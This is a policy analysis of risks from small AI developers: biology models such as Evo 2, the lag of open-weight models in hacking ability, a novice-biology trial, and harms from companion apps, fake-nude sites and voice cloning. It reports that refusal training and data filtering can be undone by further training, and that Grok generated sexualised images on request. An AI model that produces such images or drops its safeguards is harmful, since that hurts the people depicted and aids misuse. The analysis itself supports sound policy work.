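A free biology test for D is worth running only if a model like D's could cause serious harm. Governor Newsom suggested that such a model could when he vetoed SB 1047. The evidence on small developers addresses three questions: whether a model trained with little compute can be dangerous, whether a small organisation can obtain a dangerous model that someone else trained, and whether small companies are hurting people now. The answers are relevant to different rules, because the first question is about training a model, the second is mostly about releasing one, and the third is about selling a product.

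### Specialised biology models

The best-documented small model with a plausible route to serious harm is Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built it with partners that included the chip company Nvidia. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, estimate that its largest version took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The usual formula gives the same result:

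6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly more than D used. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $3 million. The table compares Evo 2 with other biology models. The estimates come from Brixi and colleagues, except the figure for the smaller Evo 2, which comes from the formula.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold | Above the 10^23 biology threshold in Biden's order |
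|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23% | Yes |
| ESM3 (proteins) | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% | Yes |
| xTrimo (proteins) | 6 × 10^23 | 6% | Yes |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 9.4 × 10^22 | 1% | Just below |
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.1% | No |

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data to reduce the risk of misuse. In tests, the model predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly, and when testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. The developers released the model for anyone to download, with a warning that further training might undo the protection.

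Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the warning was justified, because further training in some cases quickly restored knowledge that the developers had tried to exclude. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that filtering the data is not enough by itself. Wei and colleagues' results are good evidence that the safeguard is weak. They are much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because the study measured predictions on a computer and considered the model's abilities in this area still limited.

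Researchers showed the problem in tests on the smaller version of Evo 2. Even if lawmakers brought back the biology threshold from President Biden's order, that model would fall just below it.

Biology models can also produce designs that work outside a computer. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Arc Institute scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses for the first time. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and doctors might one day use similar ones against infections that resist antibiotics, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. Evo 2 was one of the models the scientists used. The experiment shows that a model far below the general compute thresholds can help experts design a working virus. The scientists had a laboratory and years of training, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an amateur could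 do.

Other biology tools raise similar concerns. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they put 13 in the highest category of concern and thought another 15 needed individual follow-up. The proportion is probably lower among all biology software, which includes less advanced tools. The ratings describe how someone could misuse a tool and don't show that anyone has.

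Experts have become somewhat more worried since 2024. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no immediate risk from the language models and biology tools then available, and described many existing studies as speculative. In August 2026 Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND plan for preventing AI-assisted biological attacks, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). She was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' proprietary ones. A revenue threshold would cover the drug companies but exempt the universities.

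#### Compute as a guide to biological risk

A lower compute threshold might not cover the most dangerous biology models either. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute is a good proxy for what such tools can do. Epoch AI found that leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as leading specialised tools, such as those that predict a protein's shape. A single threshold for both would mostly cover the protein language models, even if the specialised tools were more dangerous.

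Regulators would also have trouble checking who was above the threshold. Epoch AI's catalogue lists 361 biology models but has compute estimates for only 163 of them. In its data, the training compute of the largest protein models has grown about 3.7 times a year. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2 would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months, but the AI Act's upper tier would not cover it unless it were a general-purpose model.

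Academic groups produce some of the leading AI tools for biology. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes recent progress as incremental. Its examples include a protein-design tool that the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025, which runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor. A law could cover such groups by basing obligations on the type of training data. For example, it could require a short notice from anyone who trains a model on data about dangerous viruses. This would take little effort and would not burden the many groups whose data raises no such concern.

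General-purpose models may make these tools more dangerous by making them easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that AI agents can already choose and operate several biology tools at a basic level, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. The forum is an industry body for large developers, so it is warning about its own members' products. The finding also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that models can be more dangerous together than separately. D could test its model carefully and still not know what the model would do when used by A's next agent.

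### How soon small organisations get powerful models

A small organisation that can download a powerful model does not need to train one. Researchers estimate how far open-weight models trail the frontier by matching each one to an earlier closed model with similar performance and comparing their release dates.

Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of only four months since January. The gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months, so open-weight models have not been catching up steadily.

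*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability, which is closer to the harms that safety laws address. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests during 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

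In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, using different tests from the earlier study and the newer GLM-5.3. Unusually large advances by two closed models in April may have lengthened the lag, but the two studies differ too much to establish a trend.

Models that run on a home computer are further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

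| What researchers compared | Lag behind the frontier | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, open-weight models | About 4 months | May 2026 |
| Hacking tests by AISI | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 |
| Hacking tests by Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| General ability, models on one gaming chip | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

The price is also low enough for a two-person company or a criminal to afford. At list prices, one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models in AISI's comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

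Safeguards do little to reduce the risk once a model is public. The open-weight models rarely refused requests from AISI's testers, and the institute notes that people who have a model's parameters can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. For these reasons, and because of the results on Evo 2, a regulator should judge an open-weight model by what it could do after someone has modified it.

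#### Large companies with small training runs

The companies that make these models are not small. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have substantial funding, but their open-weight models often fall below the compute thresholds. The table gives some of Epoch AI's estimates, though Epoch AI rates the compute figures for the two closed models as speculative.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
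|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |

Six months after xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Grok 4 is above California's compute threshold, while Kimi K2.5 is below even the European one. Lowering the European threshold by a factor of three would cover all the open models in the table.

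Rules for small organisations that download a model would come too late to prevent misuse, since someone who wants to misuse it will not file a report first. The original developer's decision to publish the parameters matters more, and lawmakers could attach a testing duty to it, whatever the compute or revenue behind the model. Some policy so far has focused on closed models instead. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

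Such a duty has a drawback, because open-weight models also help small defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the incident involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

### Evidence against a large risk from small developers

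The best experiment on whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous biology found no significant effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used only the internet, and the other 77 also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resembled parts of the process of making a virus.

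Only 4 of the 77 people with access to AI finished the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required detailed analysis, and novices could not easily spot the errors.

AI may have helped modestly. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

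Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

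The trial's results contrast with models' scores on written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed experts with doctorates on open-ended biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. The trial suggests that such scores overstate how much models help beginners, but it did not include trained biologists, who can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

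The date of the trial matters for small developers. If open-weight models trail by about four months, they reached the general level of the models in the trial around the end of 2025, so the trial is a rough guide to how much a beginner could have gained from a free model in early 2026. Both open and closed models have improved since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also did not test specialised models such as Evo 2.

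#### Which developers reach new abilities first

Supporters of a compute filter expect new dangers to appear first at the frontier, and the evidence on general abilities supports this. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023 and has always found the most capable models to be closed. Some of the largest advances it has recorded came in April 2026 from two models, made by Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its general index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

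This strongly supports testing the largest developers' models first. If the tests reveal a new danger, governments and companies have some months to prepare before anyone can download a similar model. But in the same data, other developers reach the same level soon afterwards, so the warning is only useful if somebody acts on it quickly. Illinois will audit large developers once a year, but nearly all the lags in the earlier table are shorter than a year.

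Biology is an exception because the leading DNA and protein models often come from research institutes and universities. Tests at the largest AI companies would therefore not give early warning of what those models can do.

Large developers have serious incidents too, such as the one that affected Hugging Face. They have the strongest models and the most users, so a single failure can reach more people. But reporters, regulators and researchers also watch them more closely, so a list of their failures cannot show that smaller developers have fewer for their size.

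### Harm from small companies now

No public case links a small AI developer to a catastrophe. But small companies have sold products connected to serious harm to individuals, and the laws applied to them generally had no size threshold.

#### Companion apps

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. It had about 20 million monthly users by 2025, and press reports put its revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, died by suicide. She relied on general laws about negligence, defective products and consumer protection. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app had contributed to his death.

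Character's revenue was far below the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Its models were almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, since Epoch AI had counted only two models above that level by April 2025. A user threshold like the one in China's companion rules would have covered the company, which had many times the required number of users.

California responded with a separate law, Senate Bill 243, which has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, follow a procedure when users express suicidal thoughts, and remind users known to be minors to take breaks. The law has no revenue or compute threshold, and people harmed by a violation can sue. It would apply to C, which has no duties under SB 53.

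In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority used an older law, the GDPR, to fine a similar company, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion app Replika, had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had not checked users' ages. Replika had millions of users, but Luka was far smaller than a leading AI laboratory.

Large developers face similar allegations, so the alleged harms are hard to attribute to company size. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed long conversations with ChatGPT. The following month the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information on how companion chatbots affect children from Character and from much larger companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI.

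#### Sexual images of real people

Some websites use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. He used California's law against unfair business practices, which let him rely on breaches of other laws, including those on child sexual abuse material. One company, Briver, later agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. Several other sites went offline or blocked Californian visitors.

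These are very small businesses by the measures in frontier AI laws. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, studied 85 such sites in 2025 and estimated that together they might earn up to $36 million a year, about 7 per cent of California's revenue threshold. The sites also tend to adapt freely available image models, so their own training compute is tiny.

Laws that cover these operators are hard to enforce because many operators hide their names or work from abroad, and a site can return under a new address. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 therefore targets distribution. It criminalizes publishing AI-generated intimate images without consent and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's new ban covers the companies that offer the tools for making these images.

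The largest known episode involved a large company. In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Authorities in California, Britain and the EU opened investigations. xAI almost certainly met both of SB 53's scale thresholds, but the law's safety duties concern catastrophes, and none of them requires a developer to prevent fake nudes.

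#### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid for the recording, which its creator made with software from ElevenLabs, a start-up that had about 40 employees at the time.

The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under a law against misleading caller identification, and the company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. A state jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025. The size-neutral rules applied to Kramer, who ordered the calls, and to the company that carried them, but did not require the software's maker to check whose voice a customer was copying.

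Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no effective technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. The other two had such checks, which suggests that a small developer can afford them. Punishing fraudsters is less likely to work when they are abroad or anonymous, so a size-neutral duty on the developer would add protection in those cases.

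The table sets these cases side by side.

| Case | Size of the company | Covered by SB 53's main duties | Law that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 20 million monthly users, revenue in the tens of millions of dollars | No | Negligence, product liability and consumer protection |
| Replika | Millions of users | No | GDPR |
| Fake-nude websites | Up to $36 million a year for 85 sites together | No | California's unfair-competition law |
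| ElevenLabs and the Biden call | About 40 employees | No | Caller-identification law, against the caller |
| Grok images | Training compute of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue in the billions | Yes, but not for this harm | Laws on intimate images and online safety, through investigations |

Each of these harms affects individuals through an ordinary product. The harms are a strong reason to have size-neutral product rules for companies like C, but they don't show that a small company is likely to cause an epidemic or a mass cyberattack, the harms that SB 53 and similar laws are meant to prevent.

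### Why incident counts are a poor guide

Ideally, lawmakers could compare how often small and large developers cause harm. The main public source of cases is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project whose editors collect them mostly from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. Greater press interest may explain some of the increase.

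News coverage favours famous companies, so a strange answer from ChatGPT can make headlines when a similar answer from an unknown app may never reach a journalist. Victims of fake nudes often want as little publicity as possible. People who lose money to a cloned voice may not realise it was cloned, and usually cannot tell which software produced it. English-language cases are also easier for the database's editors to find. Even when the editors record a harm, they may miss the developer, because a report may name only the company whose app the victim used.

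The counts also need to be adjusted for how many people use each product. Suppose A has 300 million users and appears in 30 reported incidents, while five companies like C have 10 million users in total and appear in 10. The table shows how the comparison changes if the press reports half of A's incidents but only one in 20 of the small companies' incidents.

| | A | Five companies like C |
|---|---|---|
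| Reported incidents | 30 | 10 |
| Reported incidents per million users | 0.1 | 1 |
| Actual incidents, given the assumed reporting rates | 60 | 200 |
| Actual incidents per million users | 0.2 | 20 |

A looks three times as harmful as the small companies in the raw count, but after both corrections the small companies look a hundred times as harmful per user. The reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If journalists seek out disreputable small apps, the second correction would go in the opposite direction. Incidents also vary too much in severity for a simple count, which gives an embarrassing answer and a death the same weight.

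Mandatory reporting could produce better data, but the American frontier laws require it only from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and only for the most serious incidents. The official records will therefore contain nothing from companies like C or groups like D. A legislature that later consults these records to decide whether small developers need rules will find no reported incidents, because small developers were not required to report them.
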